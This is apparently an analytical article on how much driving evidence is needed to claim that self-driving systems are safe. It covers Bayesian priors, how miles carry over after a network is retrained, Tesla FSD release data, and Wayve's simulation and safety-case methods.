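The fleet data in the 2019 study were Waymo's 528 disengagements in California over 51 months. The researchers analyzed them with eight reliability growth models, which extrapolate the trend in failures as engineers correct faults, and not with the conservative method. Because Waymo reported monthly totals, the researchers had to generate random positions for the disengagements within each month.

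Most of the models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. After the researchers used the models' past errors to correct them, the best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles. They considered such forecasts useful for planning tests but unsuitable for deciding whether a car is safe. A new release could be far more dangerous than the last, and the forecast would not change until failures appeared.

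The mileage requirements for deaths are therefore hypothetical calculations and say nothing about how safe Waymo's cars were.

### Where prior confidence could come from

The formula takes t as given and doesn't provide a way to find it. In 2019 Zhao and colleagues called the source of sufficiently strong prior beliefs "an unsolved problem". The problem is especially difficult for an end-to-end network, because nobody can check its rules against a specification.

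An assessor could ask what fraction of systems developed and checked in the same way later proved safe. To show with 95 percent confidence that at least 90 percent of such systems are safe, the assessor would need 29 safe ones in a row. Confirming that one of them had a tenth of the human death rate would take about 2.7 billion death-free miles. No such collection of driving networks exists, and networks trained on different data may not be comparable. Even expensive verification does not guarantee safety. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, point out that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

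**Expert judgement.** *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) recommends formal interviews in which experts review the tests and the development process, then state their confidence. American nuclear risk assessments have used this approach. It makes the reasoning easier to audit but does not produce a single correct value. If reasonable experts choose values between 0.5 and 0.9, the requirement in the worked example ranges from 300 million miles at 0.5 to 76 million at 0.9. A developer that picks the experts after seeing the road results could pick those likely to give the value it needs.

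Zhao and colleagues mainly propose pairing the network with a safety monitor, a simpler program that can brake or stop the car. If the monitor contains no machine learning, engineers can verify it by conventional methods and base t on it instead of on the network. Bishop and colleagues find this plausible for a lorry in a mine but not for consumer cars on public roads. Dangerous situations in traffic can be too complex for a simple check, and a monitor that stopped the car at every possible conflict would make it too slow to be useful.

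The monitor also needs the positions of other road users. If these come from a neural network, engineers can inspect the monitor's braking rule but not the perception it depends on. When the driving network improves, the remaining failures can be harder for the monitor to catch, as they can be for a supervising driver. An outside assessor can't give Wayve's "safety expert sub-system" any credit without knowing how it works.

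Simulation can expose a bad system quickly. *TeraSim* (2025) describes about 6,000 simulated tests of the planning module in Autoware Universe, a modular driving system. The planner crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The simulator gave the planner the exact position of every object, but an end-to-end network would need realistic camera images.

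Doubts about the simulator also limit t. If an assessor is only 80 percent confident that simulated results carry over to real roads, t stays at 0.8 in the worst case, however many miles the developer simulates, and the fleet would still need 159 million real miles. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formal comparison of simulated and real outcomes, which could reduce that doubt. Closed-course tests avoid artificial images, but 3,000 staged hazards without a failure show only that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 similar hazards.

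A reliability growth model, which forecasts from past trends, could supply the prior for a new release. Zhao and colleagues say that engineers would first have to remove unnecessary takeovers from the data and add hazards that drivers missed. They would also need to show that the model's 99 percent forecasts are right about 99 percent of the time, which researchers have rarely tested.

None of these sources now justifies 90 percent confidence that an end-to-end network on its own has a tenth of the death rate of human drivers. If that confidence is 50 percent, the conservative method requires slightly more miles than the zero-event bound. For these systems, the method is currently more useful for showing how much a safety claim depends on prior belief than for reducing the driving needed.

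### Different roads and different failures

The derivation uses a single rate for all miles. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, argues that this can make a supposedly conservative result too optimistic. In an invented example, a fleet drives 500 miles in five kinds of conditions without an accident. The prior confidence that its accident rate is below 3 per 1,000 miles is 82 percent. After the test, the conservative method gives 93 percent, but a model with a separate rate for each condition gives only 76 percent.

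Confidence falls in the detailed model because the fleet drove 127 of its miles in the most dangerous condition. Based on those miles, the model raises that condition's expected share of future driving from 10 to 23 percent. That would be a mistake if the developer had chosen difficult roads on purpose.

Popov's figure of 93 percent also appears to be too high. Popov treats the 82 percent confidence as if it applied to a rate of 1 per 1,000 miles, but Popov's prior gives a rate that low only a 3 percent chance. If the 82 percent were used correctly, the clean miles would not change it, because in the worst case they can't distinguish a rate just below the target from one just above it. But 82 percent is still higher than 76, so the criticism holds. FSD's collision rates differ enough between types of road for this to matter.

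Popov also argues that the method overreacts to accidents. With two accidents in the same 500 miles, its confidence that the rate is below 2 per 1,000 drops to 0.003 percent, compared with 34 percent in the detailed model.

Salako and Muhammad reply that the method guarantees a worst case only among priors that use the same evidence and the same statistical model, and that an assessor who knows the driving conditions should include them. They find a similar problem when an assessor ignores the type of failure. Their example is a safety monitor that can either brake needlessly or miss a hazard. In one calculation, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. An assessor who takes the type of error into account then needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain the earlier confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who counts all errors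 together.

They also tested the assumption that successive results are independent. If the assessor has any doubt about it, worst-case confidence first rises as failure-free results accumulate but eventually falls towards zero, because a very long failure-free run might mean only that conditions stayed easy.

### Moving to new conditions and larger fleets

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car whose software stays the same while the season changes. In its example, the assessor is 90 percent confident that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, confidence that the car meets its summer target is 84 percent. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises that to 90 percent, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter driving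 adds little, because it can't remove the doubt about whether the seasons are comparable. The paper also includes related theorems for cases where the system itself is replaced.

Bishop and colleagues instead ask how likely a fleet is to avoid any crash caused by its software over a limited future period, which suits a cautious rollout. If the assessor is 90 percent confident that the software has no dangerous fault, a record without such crashes supports about 94 percent confidence that the fleet will avoid them for a period five times as long. If the fleet stayed the same size, two months without such a crash would support that confidence for the next ten. If production added cars at a steady rate, one year without such a crash would support it for about another year and a half.

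The result again depends heavily on the prior. With 50 percent prior confidence that the software is faultless, two months without a crash support 95 percent confidence in crash-free driving for only the next 12 days. Few people would put an end-to-end network's chance of being faultless as high as 50 percent. The researchers also offer a version of the argument for software with a very small failure rate, but they expect that for consumer cars it would at first cover only short periods. In either version, one crash removes all the confidence gained.

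Once a fleet has had enough crashes, analysts can estimate a prior from the data. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies an ordinary Bayesian model to federal crash reports on automated vehicles. The model combines each city's crash rate with the average across cities. Phoenix, with 47 million miles, gets 46 percent of its estimate from its own record, while Austin, with 7 million, gets 12 percent. The method is useful for setting insurance premiums, but it can't supply a prior for a new kind of system with no crash record anywhere.

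No carmaker or regulator seems to have published a safety decision based on conservative Bayesian inference. A regulator could use it without agreeing on a value of t, by calculating how much prior confidence a developer's claim requires. In the worked example, a developer with 10 million death-free miles can be 95 percent confident of matching human drivers only if it was already 94.5 percent confident that its system had at most a tenth of their death rate. With 100 million death-free miles, it would still need to have been 88 percent confident. The regulator could then ask what evidence justified that confidence before the test began.

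## What miles still count after the network is retrained

The calculations so far use a single crash rate for each driving system. But Tesla replaces the network in its customers' cars several times a year. Most of the miles on record come from earlier networks, while a buyer or regulator wants to know the crash rate of the current one.

### Patching a rule and retraining a network

Before version 12, Tesla's engineers could change one behaviour at a time. In early 2022 the company recalled 53,822 cars because FSD could roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour when it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. The rolling stop was an explicitly coded feature with a list of conditions, and Tesla switched it off in a software update. An engineer could read the change and see that it affected stop signs and very little else.

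To change how an end-to-end network treats stop signs, engineers have to retrain it, either with more examples of full stops or with rewards for full stops in simulation. Training can adjust all the weights, and those that handle stop signs also help handle cyclists and merging lorries. The new network may stop properly but give cyclists less room. In mid-2024 Elon Musk described a mild case of this problem, in which a release in the 12.4 series needed far fewer interventions but drove less smoothly.

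Strictly speaking, a retrained network is a new system with no miles. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, takes this view. It accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions, according to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*. They think this wastes useful evidence, because small changes seldom make a system radically less reliable. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues similarly complain that assessors tend to count either all of the old evidence or none of it. Any particular amount in between is hard to justify.

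### Many networks in one total

| FSD version | Reached first customers | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | January 2024 | A network replaces hand-written code on city streets |
| 12.5 | Highway change around the end of September 2024 | A network also drives on highways |
| 13 | Around December 1, 2024 | Full-resolution video; starting from park, reversing and parking |
| 14 | October 2025 | Choice of where to park on arrival; pulling over for emergency vehicles; detours around blocked roads |
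| 14.2 | November 2025 | More detailed processing of camera images; release to many more drivers |
| 14.3.3 | May 2026 | A counter of miles since the last intervention |

Customers' total mileage passed 10 billion in May 2026 and 14 billion in August. Version 14.3.3 and later versions can therefore account for only about 4 billion of those miles, even if every car received 14.3.3 immediately. Drive Tesla Canada's report of 830 major collisions in 4.4 billion miles also combines versions.

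Combining miles from before and after retraining can hide a bad release. Suppose one network has 0.19 major collisions per million miles over 4 billion miles, and its successor has twice that rate over its first 100 million. The old network has 760 collisions and the new one 38, so the combined rate is 0.195 per million miles, less than 3 percent above the old rate. Counted separately, the new network's 38 collisions would be alarming. At the old rate, we would expect 19, and chance would produce 38 or more less than once in 10,000 times.

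Publishing miles and crashes for each release would solve this. Salako and Muhammad list the software version among the details a vehicle can log with each decision. But Tesla withholds the version from the public copies of its federal crash reports.

### What the change from 2024 to 2025 shows

Tesla's evidence dashboard gives rates by year, and comparing 2024 with 2025 is close to comparing versions 12 and 13. Manual mileage in the fourth quarter of 2024 is only 36 percent of the third quarter's, so that year's data seem to stop in early November, before version 13 reached customers. The 2025 data stop at about the same point in the year, so they cover mostly version 13, with a few weeks of version 14.

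On urban collector roads, the major-collision rate fell from 0.67 per million miles in 2024 to 0.38 in 2025. The 2024 rate implies about 53 collisions in 79 million miles, compared with 162 in 423 million in 2025. The later rate is 0.57 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent interval of 0.42 to 0.78, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

Better software is a plausible explanation, but the drivers changed as well. FSD mileage on these roads grew more than fivefold, so new users or new habits account for most of the 2025 miles. Tesla attributes the growing share of non-highway driving to version 13, but its quarterly figures suggest the shift began earlier. The highway share of FSD miles fell from 73 percent in early 2024 to 66 percent just before version 13 arrived, then by only three more points, to 63 percent, by the third quarter of 2025.

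On highways, the change in the major-collision rate was not statistically significant, but there were too few collisions to detect an improvement smaller than about 30 percent. At the 2025 rate, the 288 million highway miles driven in 2024 would have included about 34 major collisions. Hand-written code probably still controlled the cars for most of those miles. If so, replacing it with a network made no detectable difference to the rate of major highway collisions.

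The move from version 12 to version 13 is a single retraining, so it is weak evidence of how often retraining makes a system safer. By the earlier calculation for similar systems, it would take 29 harmless retrainings in a row, each followed by enough miles to show that it was harmless, to establish that at least 90 percent do no harm. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to a learned system may make its failure rate rise and fall without a clear downward trend.

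Tesla's later figures don't clearly show that the rapid improvement continued, since miles per major collision rose by only about 8 percent as version 14 spread. A falling collision rate is a reason to expect the next release to be safe enough to test, but it isn't a substitute for testing that release.

### How long it takes to replace the evidence

If the old miles don't count, the recovery time is the number of miles required divided by the number driven each day. Tesla's customers drove about 20 million miles a day with FSD in early 2026. A test fleet of 100 cars, each driving 200 miles a day, covers 20,000.

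| Claim about the new release | Miles needed | Tesla's customers | 100 test cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor-collision rate no higher than in manual driving, with none observed | 1.9 million | 2 hours | 3 months |
| Major-collision rate no higher, with none observed | 5.9 million | 7 hours | 10 months |
| 20 percent fewer major collisions | 244 million | 12 days | 33 years |
| Death rate no higher than the human one, with none observed | 275 million | 2 weeks | 38 years |
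| 20 percent fewer deaths | 11 billion | 18 months | 1,500 years |

Safety claims that require a record with no collisions are unrealistic for a fleet this large, since FSD users have about four major collisions a day. Even two weeks without a death would take luck, because a new release with half the human death rate would have only a 22 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without one.

Tesla can therefore learn quickly whether a release has changed the rate of fairly common crashes. Changes in the death rate are harder to detect, because Tesla would probably replace the network long before it had driven 11 billion miles. Putting more cars on the road also doesn't make rare conditions arrive faster. For example, a North American fleet that drives 275 million miles in two weeks of July will encounter almost no snow.

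These miles are also supervised, and drivers may watch an unfamiliar release more closely at first than they will a month later. A company that wants to remove the driver can't use those two weeks to show how often the network would crash without one.

### What a belief in improvement is worth

Developers usually have reasons to think that a new network is better. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated how much such a belief supports. Suppose the old system fails on a known fraction q of trips, and the assessor has confidence φ that the new one is no worse. Before any testing, the highest expected failure rate consistent with those beliefs is

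1 − φ(1 − q)

Suppose q is 1 in 1,000. If φ is 1, we are certain the new system is no worse than the old one, but we can't claim it is better, so the result is also 1 in 1,000. If φ is 0.9, the result is about 1 in 10, because the 10 percent doubt includes the possibility that the new system fails on every trip.

A little failure-free testing largely rules out very high failure rates. In one example, the assessor is 99 percent sure that the old system fails on at most 1 trip in 1,000, and 90 percent sure that the new one is no worse. Ten trips without a failure reduce the new system's worst-case expected failure rate from 11 percent to 0.5 percent, and 1,000 reduce it to just over 0.1 percent. No number of failure-free trips brings it below 0.1 percent, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates.

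A common shortcut is to use the old system's record as the prior distribution for the new one. Littlewood and colleagues show that this can be too optimistic, even if the new system is certainly no worse than the old one. Suppose an old network is equally likely to be good, with one hazardous failure per million miles, or bad, with one per 10,000. The new network then drives 50,000 miles without a failure. If the assessor assumes the new network has the same two possible failure rates, with the same odds, the test almost rules out a bad network, and the expected failure rate is one per 590,000 miles.

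But perhaps retraining would have turned a bad network into a mediocre one that fails once every 50,000 miles. Such a network has a 37 percent chance of passing the test, so the clean record doesn't rule it out. The expected failure rate is then one per 160,000 miles, almost four times as high, even though retraining could only have improved the network.

### How many old miles carry over

Salako, Strigini and Zhao worked out how old miles affect the number of new ones needed. In their example the human death rate is rounded to one per 100 million miles, and the assessor is 90 percent confident that each system is at least a hundred times safer than that. The assessor is also 95 percent confident that the new situation is no more dangerous than the old. Their example concerns a car moving to another city, but the formula also applies to a new version of the software. It gives these requirements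 for 95 percent confidence that the new system is at least as safe as human drivers:

| Old miles without a death | New miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| Old system ignored | 76 million |
| 100 million | 44 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 1 billion | 21 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

Evidence from the old system helps considerably at first, but beyond about 460 million miles, more of it increases the number of new miles needed. The assessor has allowed a 5 percent chance that the new system is worse, without specifying how safe each system would then be. The least favourable possibility is that the old system is almost perfect and the new one just misses the target. Each clean mile driven by the old system makes this possibility more likely, because it is evidence that the old system is almost perfect.

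*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) uses a stronger assumption to avoid the paradox that good evidence about the old network can lower confidence in the new one. The assessor must have the same confidence φ that the new system is no worse than the old one, *however safe the old one is*. The paper studies cases in which φ is higher than the assessor's prior confidence in either system on its own. As the number of clean old miles grows without limit, the worst-case confidence in the new system approaches the value given by the earlier formula for a single system, with φ in place of the prior confidence t. Before the new network drives a mile, this value is φ, so even an unlimited clean record for the old network cannot raise confidence in the new one above the assessor's confidence in the change. Even with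 such a record, if φ is 0.9 and the other values match the earlier example, the new network needs 76 million death-free miles to reach 95 percent confidence. Tesla's customers would drive that far in four days, and the 100 test cars would take more than ten years.

Whether an assessor can make the stronger assumption depends on the kind of change. Salako and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor to an unchanged system. Unless the monitor itself causes harm, the combined system can fail only where the old one would have, so it should be no worse, however good the old system was. Fixing a known defect without changing anything else supports a similar claim, though with some doubt because fixes can introduce new faults.

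They also consider a replacement built with generally better methods. Such a system is usually better than its predecessor but may be worse, especially if the predecessor was unusually good. Retraining a network on more data looks most like this kind of change, since even a good training process doesn't establish that the new network fails only where the last one did. Most retrained networks would therefore qualify only for the weaker result, in which extending a clean record eventually stops helping.

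### Building confidence between updates

Airlines and regulators face a similar problem with a new aircraft. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that an aircraft type might make about 1,000 test flights before certification, while the Airbus A320 series had made more than 62 million flights. The tests can't show that a type will be safe for its whole life. They may give enough confidence to fly a small fleet for the first six months, and if those months pass without a failure, that experience supports flying a larger fleet for the next six.

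Bishop and colleagues' method for a cautious rollout follows the same reasoning, but it assumes a constant failure rate, so for consumer cars it would apply only between upgrades. In the earlier example, a crash-free period supported confidence in a period five times as long. If a company updates a fixed fleet every four weeks, the first five days without a crash caused by the software would therefore support confidence in the other 23, and the count would restart with the next release.

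The company could still count the earlier days if it showed convincingly that the update did not reduce safety, which again requires evidence about the update itself.

### Testing, staged release and withdrawal

Developers commonly look for such evidence with a regression suite, a library of recorded or simulated situations that they rerun on every new network. If a network passes all 10,000 situations in a suite, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3 failures per 10,000 similar situations. But engineers often choose these situations because earlier networks failed in them, and may have trained the new network on similar ones. Passing is good evidence that old faults have not returned, but much weaker evidence about new faults, which may appear in situations that every earlier network handled correctly. Developers would catch more new faults by also replaying ordinary driving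 and reviewing the clips where the old and new networks choose different paths.

Tesla usually gives a new version to employees and a small group of customers before releasing it widely. How reliably this catches an error depends on the size of the error. If a release doubles the major-collision rate from 0.2 to 0.4 per million miles, the expected number of major collisions over 45 million miles rises from 9 to 18. If Tesla investigates whenever the count reaches 15, it has a 79 percent chance of catching the change and a 4 percent chance of a false alarm. The whole fleet covers that distance in a little over two days, but 1 percent of the fleet needs more than seven months.

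Releasing an update to a small group of cars first greatly limits the harm from large errors. If an update made major collisions ten times as frequent and Tesla took a week to withdraw it, releasing it to the whole fleet would cause about 250 extra collisions, while releasing it to 1 percent of the fleet would cause two or three. Choosing the first cars at random would give the fairest comparison, because people who volunteer for early versions may supervise the system differently from other owners.

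Some faults appear only after release. In October 2021 Tesla released version 10.3 of FSD, which still used the older design, and drivers soon reported false collision warnings and unexpected braking. Tesla returned cars to the previous version within about a day and later recalled 11,704 vehicles. The company traced the problem to a communication fault between two chips in the car's computer. Musk said at the time that internal testing could not cover every hardware configuration in every condition. Drivers noticed this fault quickly because it produced obvious warnings, but a network that has become slightly worse at estimating gaps in traffic may show no obvious sign of it.

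The rules on updates deal mainly with process. UN Regulation 156, which the European Union applies to new cars, requires manufacturers to manage and record software updates and to assess whether each one affects an approved system. If it does, the manufacturer may need a new or extended approval. If an installation fails, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. This requirement does not cover a network that installs correctly but drives worse than the previous version.

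In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA does not approve updates before release. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must recall the affected cars, even if the fix is another software download. Neither the UN regulation nor American federal law requires a retrained network to drive a set number of miles before customers receive it.

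## How Wayve argues for safety without a large customer fleet

The first consumer cars with Wayve's AI Driver are due in 2027, so Wayve doesn't yet have a customer fleet like Tesla's. Its safety argument therefore depends much more on tests than Tesla's does.

### Fifteen cars in London

Wayve's first public service began in London on September 3, 2026. Transport for London approved up to 15 Ford Mustang Mach-Es for a one-year trial, according to *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026). Passengers book through Uber, and a licensed driver sits behind the wheel on every trip.

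In June 2025, the University of Cambridge's *Wayve* reported that the companies planned public trials of fully autonomous cars. They launched with private hire licences instead, which require a driver who stays ready to intervene and is legally responsible for the journey. A British permit scheme has allowed driverless trials since May 15. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that no operator in London had completed even the first stage as of September 4.

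If each of the 15 cars drives 100 miles a day, the fleet will cover about 550,000 miles in the year. European customers driving Teslas manually had 1.17 collisions per million miles, and at that rate the London cars would average 0.64 collisions a year. A fleet no safer than those customers would have a 53 percent chance of finishing the year without a collision. Driving in London is probably more dangerous per mile than the European average, but even at twice the collision rate the chance would be 28 percent.

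The trial could measure takeovers much better. If drivers had to take over once every 500 miles, the trial would record about 1,100 takeovers, enough to estimate the rate to within 6 percent.

The consumer cars will also need supervision at first. Nissan plans to use the AI Driver in its ProPILOT driver-assistance system, which Shirouzu reports will appear in Japan on the Elgrand van by March 2028. Mercedes-Benz signed a production agreement in September 2026 for driver assistance in cities and on motorways within two years (Popa, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz is putting a British AI driver into its production cars*). Stellantis plans to supply Uber's network with robotaxis that use Wayve's system.

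### "Safe by design"

In the Sequoia Capital interview, Alex Kendall said that Wayve can't just add more data and hope the network's errors disappear. He said the company needs an architecture that is "safe by design", meaning functionally safe and able to support a "robust behavioral safety case".

Functional safety concerns malfunctions, such as a camera that stops working, while behavioural safety concerns bad decisions by a system with no malfunction. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an automated car that correctly detects a driver cutting in front of it but brakes so hard that the vehicle behind hits it.

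Wayve and Waymo disagree about how to prevent such decisions. Kendall thinks that combining a learned system with hand-written rules often gives "the worst of both worlds", and one of his vice presidents told Reuters that pre-programmed safety logic becomes brittle in unusual situations. Waymo replied that end-to-end models "aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale", and it keeps a rule-based layer. Neither company's statement includes a measurement that would settle the question.

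Wayve's alternative is the safety map, which identifies safe paths through the traffic. The map is less useful as a check on the planner if both fail at the same moments. Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous path every 1,000 miles and the map misses 1 in 100 of them. If the two kinds of error are independent, a dangerous path gets through every 100,000 miles. But if half of the dangerous paths come from an object that neither the planner nor the map detects, one gets through about every 2,000 miles. Shirouzu describes the map as an output of the end-to-end driving engine, so some shared errors seem likely. Wayve could test this by removing objects from the sensor data and counting how often the map still rejects the dangerous path.

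Wayve's safety case may be unfinished. In an undated job advertisement, the company sought an engineer to define the main claims, arguments and evidence for its first robotaxi and driver-assistance products. The engineer would work independently of the teams building those products, which is sensible, but customers and regulators would still need to see the finished safety case.

| Part of the argument | Type of claim | What Wayve and its partners have announced | What their announcements leave out |
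|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Engineering | It is "safe by design" | Tests of that claim |
| Safety map | Engineering | It identifies safe paths | How often it misses a dangerous one |
| Road tests with safety drivers | Statistical | Hands-free testing in London since 2020 | Total miles, interventions and crashes |
| Drives in unfamiliar cities | Statistical | Number of cities and amount of local data | Distance and interventions in each city |
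| Generated video | Statistical | Results "closely" match real driving | Error rates |
| Checks of training and test data | Engineering, with some statistics | The method | Scores for Wayve's own data |

Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* describes a three-hour demonstration drive from Sunnyvale to San Francisco and back without human intervention. By the rule of three, this result is compatible with a true rate as high as one intervention per hour.

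### Drives in more than 500 cities

Wayve (2026) announced in February that it had tested a single model in more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan during 2025. It calls these drives "zero-shot" because engineers did not adjust the model for each city beforehand. The model had no training data from 219 of the cities, less than 10 km of driving data from another 260, and less than 100 km from another 81.

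The implied argument is that a network that can handle hundreds of unfamiliar cities will handle the next one. This is a reasonable way to test whether the network has merely memorised local roads, but it provides little evidence about crash rates. If Wayve drove 50 km in each of the 560 cities, the total would be about 17,400 miles, and a crash-free record would show only that the crash rate was below one per 5,800 miles.

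Interventions would be more informative. If safety drivers stepped in once every 50 km, both in the 219 cities with no local data and in the other 341, Wayve would have 219 interventions in the first group and 341 in the second. It could then compare the two rates with a margin of error of about 18 percent. Similar rates would be good evidence that local data made little difference, provided the routes were equally difficult and the drivers had the same instructions. Choosing cities and routes at random before the tour would strengthen this evidence.

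### Sampling rare scenarios

Wayve also tests its network in simulated scenarios. A pass rate over a list of scenarios can't give a crash rate, because it ignores how often each scenario happens on the road. Liu and colleagues use importance sampling to solve this problem. They make dangerous events more common in the simulator, then reduce the weight of each crash to compensate:

crash probability = average of [crash × p(x)/q(x)]

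Here x is a simulated drive, "crash" is 1 if the car crashes and 0 if not, p(x) is the probability of that drive in real traffic, and q(x) is its probability in the test.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out suddenly at 1 in 100,000 real junctions, but at half of the simulated ones. Each simulated crash then has a weight of (1/100,000)/(1/2), or 1/50,000. If 10,000 simulated junctions produce 50 crashes, the estimate is one crash per 10 million real junctions. Without importance sampling, producing 50 crashes would take about 500 million simulated junctions.

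This method greatly reduces the testing needed, but its estimate is only as accurate as p(x). If pedestrians step out at 1 in 20,000 junctions, the true crash rate is five times higher than the estimate. The estimate also leaves out any hazard missing from the simulator. Wayve could validate the method by predicting the rate of a fairly common event, such as hard braking for pedestrians, and checking the prediction on roads not used to build the simulator.

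A list of only strange events would also be misleading. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90 percent of automated-vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

### Generated video

Wayve produces camera images for simulated tests with GAIA, a series of generative world models, which are networks trained to predict how a scene will look as it unfolds. *GAIA-2* (2025) describes a version that generates matching video for several cameras at once and lets engineers control the scene. James (2025) reports in *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* that the latest version, GAIA-3, has 15 billion parameters, twice as many as GAIA-2. It can create dangerous variations of a recorded drive, change the lighting or weather, and show the same scene from another car's camera positions.

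According to Wayve, early studies show that tests in GAIA-3 closely mirror real driving. But a high rate of agreement can hide missed failures. Suppose engineers recreate 1,000 real situations, including 20 in which the network failed on the road. In the generated versions, it fails in 15 of those 20 and in 5 others. The outcomes match in 99 percent of cases, yet the simulator misses a quarter of the real failures. With only 20 failures in the sample, the true share missed could be anywhere from 9 to 49 percent.

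Wayve also reports that GAIA-3 cut the rejection rate for synthetic tests by a factor of five, which presumably means that engineers discard fewer unusable videos. The figure is hard to interpret without the original rate. If GAIA-3 is worst at generating rare hazards, discarding its bad videos could leave a test set that is too easy.

Outside researchers have found problems with world models and with how developers evaluate them. *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents* (2025) catalogues common faults in leading models' predictions. In *DrivingGen* (2026), Zhou, Shao and colleagues argue that ordinary measures of video quality overlook visual factors that matter for safety. For example, a video can look convincing even though a distant cyclist disappears between frames.

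The driving network and its simulator may also share blind spots. Kendall says generated data recombines and magnifies real data without replacing it, so a hazard absent from Wayve's recordings may be absent from GAIA's videos too. GAIA-2 can also take a driving model's internal representation of a scene as input, so if the driving model has failed to represent a fallen branch, the generated scene may omit it.

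A good validation would use real failures that neither network had seen in training. Engineers would recreate each situation in the simulator, starting just before the error, and publish how many failures the simulator reproduced and how many it produced that did not happen in reality. Wayve and the University of Warwick are working on this kind of validation in DriveSafeSim, a project with British government funding.

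### DriveSafeAI

Wayve also leads DriveSafeAI, a £1.9 million project with Warwick. Its four subjects are scenario generation, architecture, model evaluation and simulator validation (Gopal, 2024, *Wayve and WMG launch DriveSafeAI microsite to support AI safety*). Zenzic's *DriveSafeAI* says an independent committee will advise the project.

Its main published product is OASISS, a method for judging whether a developer's training and test data suit the place where a car will drive. The University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) describes three steps:

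1. **Completeness.** The assessor checks that the data include every condition the car may meet. A car for London needs some snow in its data even if its developer does not intend it to drive in snow.
2. **Representativeness.** The assessor compares how often each condition appears in the data and in the real place, such as the distribution of rainfall over time.
3. **Acceptability argument.** The developer explains any gaps and gives evidence that the system is still safe.

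The university overstates what the framework can do when it says that it will determine whether a system is safe enough for real roads. A network can train on a perfectly representative set of rainy drives and still drive badly in rain. Representative data may also contain too few rare hazards. A set of 10,000 scenarios has only about a 10 percent chance of including an event that happens once in 100,000 scenarios, so a developer needs extra examples of such events and has to weight them correctly when estimating risk.

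Researchers could test OASISS using Wayve's city drives. They would score the training data against the conditions in each city, use the scores to predict where safety drivers would intervene most often, and compare the predictions with the intervention records. If low scores did not predict more interventions, OASISS would be a useful checklist but poor evidence of safety.

Siddartha Khastgir, who leads Warwick's work on safe autonomy, told Reuters that end-to-end systems should be faster to develop and deploy, but that he "wouldn't say that one technology is safer than the other".

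### A careful and competent driver

To operate self-driving cars in Great Britain, Wayve will have to meet a legal standard stricter than average human driving. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles meant to make these cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government proposed ten principles in June 2026, in a consultation that closed on September 9, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The Department for Transport's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* groups expected behaviour into five themes: vehicle control, hazard anticipation and reaction, traffic rules, interaction with other road users, and adapting to road conditions. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026) says the principles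 will guide authorisation and a yearly evaluation of each fleet's performance. The government expects to have the full framework in place by late 2027.

One way to make the standard measurable is to adjust the baseline. Suppose people drive 10 percent of their miles drunk, exhausted, distracted or far too fast, and crash five times as often on those miles. If the careful rate is 1, the average is

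0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4

A system exactly as safe as the average driver would then have 40 percent more crashes than a careful driver. To meet the standard, a system would need a crash rate no more than 0.71 times the average driver's. The real inputs are hard to find. Police may record that a driver in a crash was drunk, but crash records do not show how many miles people drive drunk without crashing.

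The other way is to compare the system with a model of a careful driver in each dangerous situation. At 30 mph, a driver who takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² stops in about 26 metres. If a child runs out 30 metres ahead, the system should avoid a collision. If the child is 20 metres ahead, the model driver would hit them, so the system could hit them too and still pass a test that starts when the child appears. But a careful driver passing a school might already have slowed to 20 mph, and would stop in 15 metres. The test doesn't measure whether the system anticipates danger in this way.

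A complete claim for London might be: "Without a supervising driver, these cars have no more injury crashes per mile than sober, attentive drivers who obey the speed limit on the same streets, with 95 percent confidence." The current service can't test that claim because every car has a supervising driver.

### One network in many cars

Wayve wants to spread the cost of one network over many brands, and would benefit from combining their safety records. But the cars will have different brakes, computers and driver monitoring. Some will have only cameras, while others will add radar or lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Carmakers will also be able to customise how the system drives. Wayve distils the AI Driver from a larger foundation model, training a smaller network to reproduce the larger one's behaviour, so tests of the larger model don't automatically apply to the version in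 the car.

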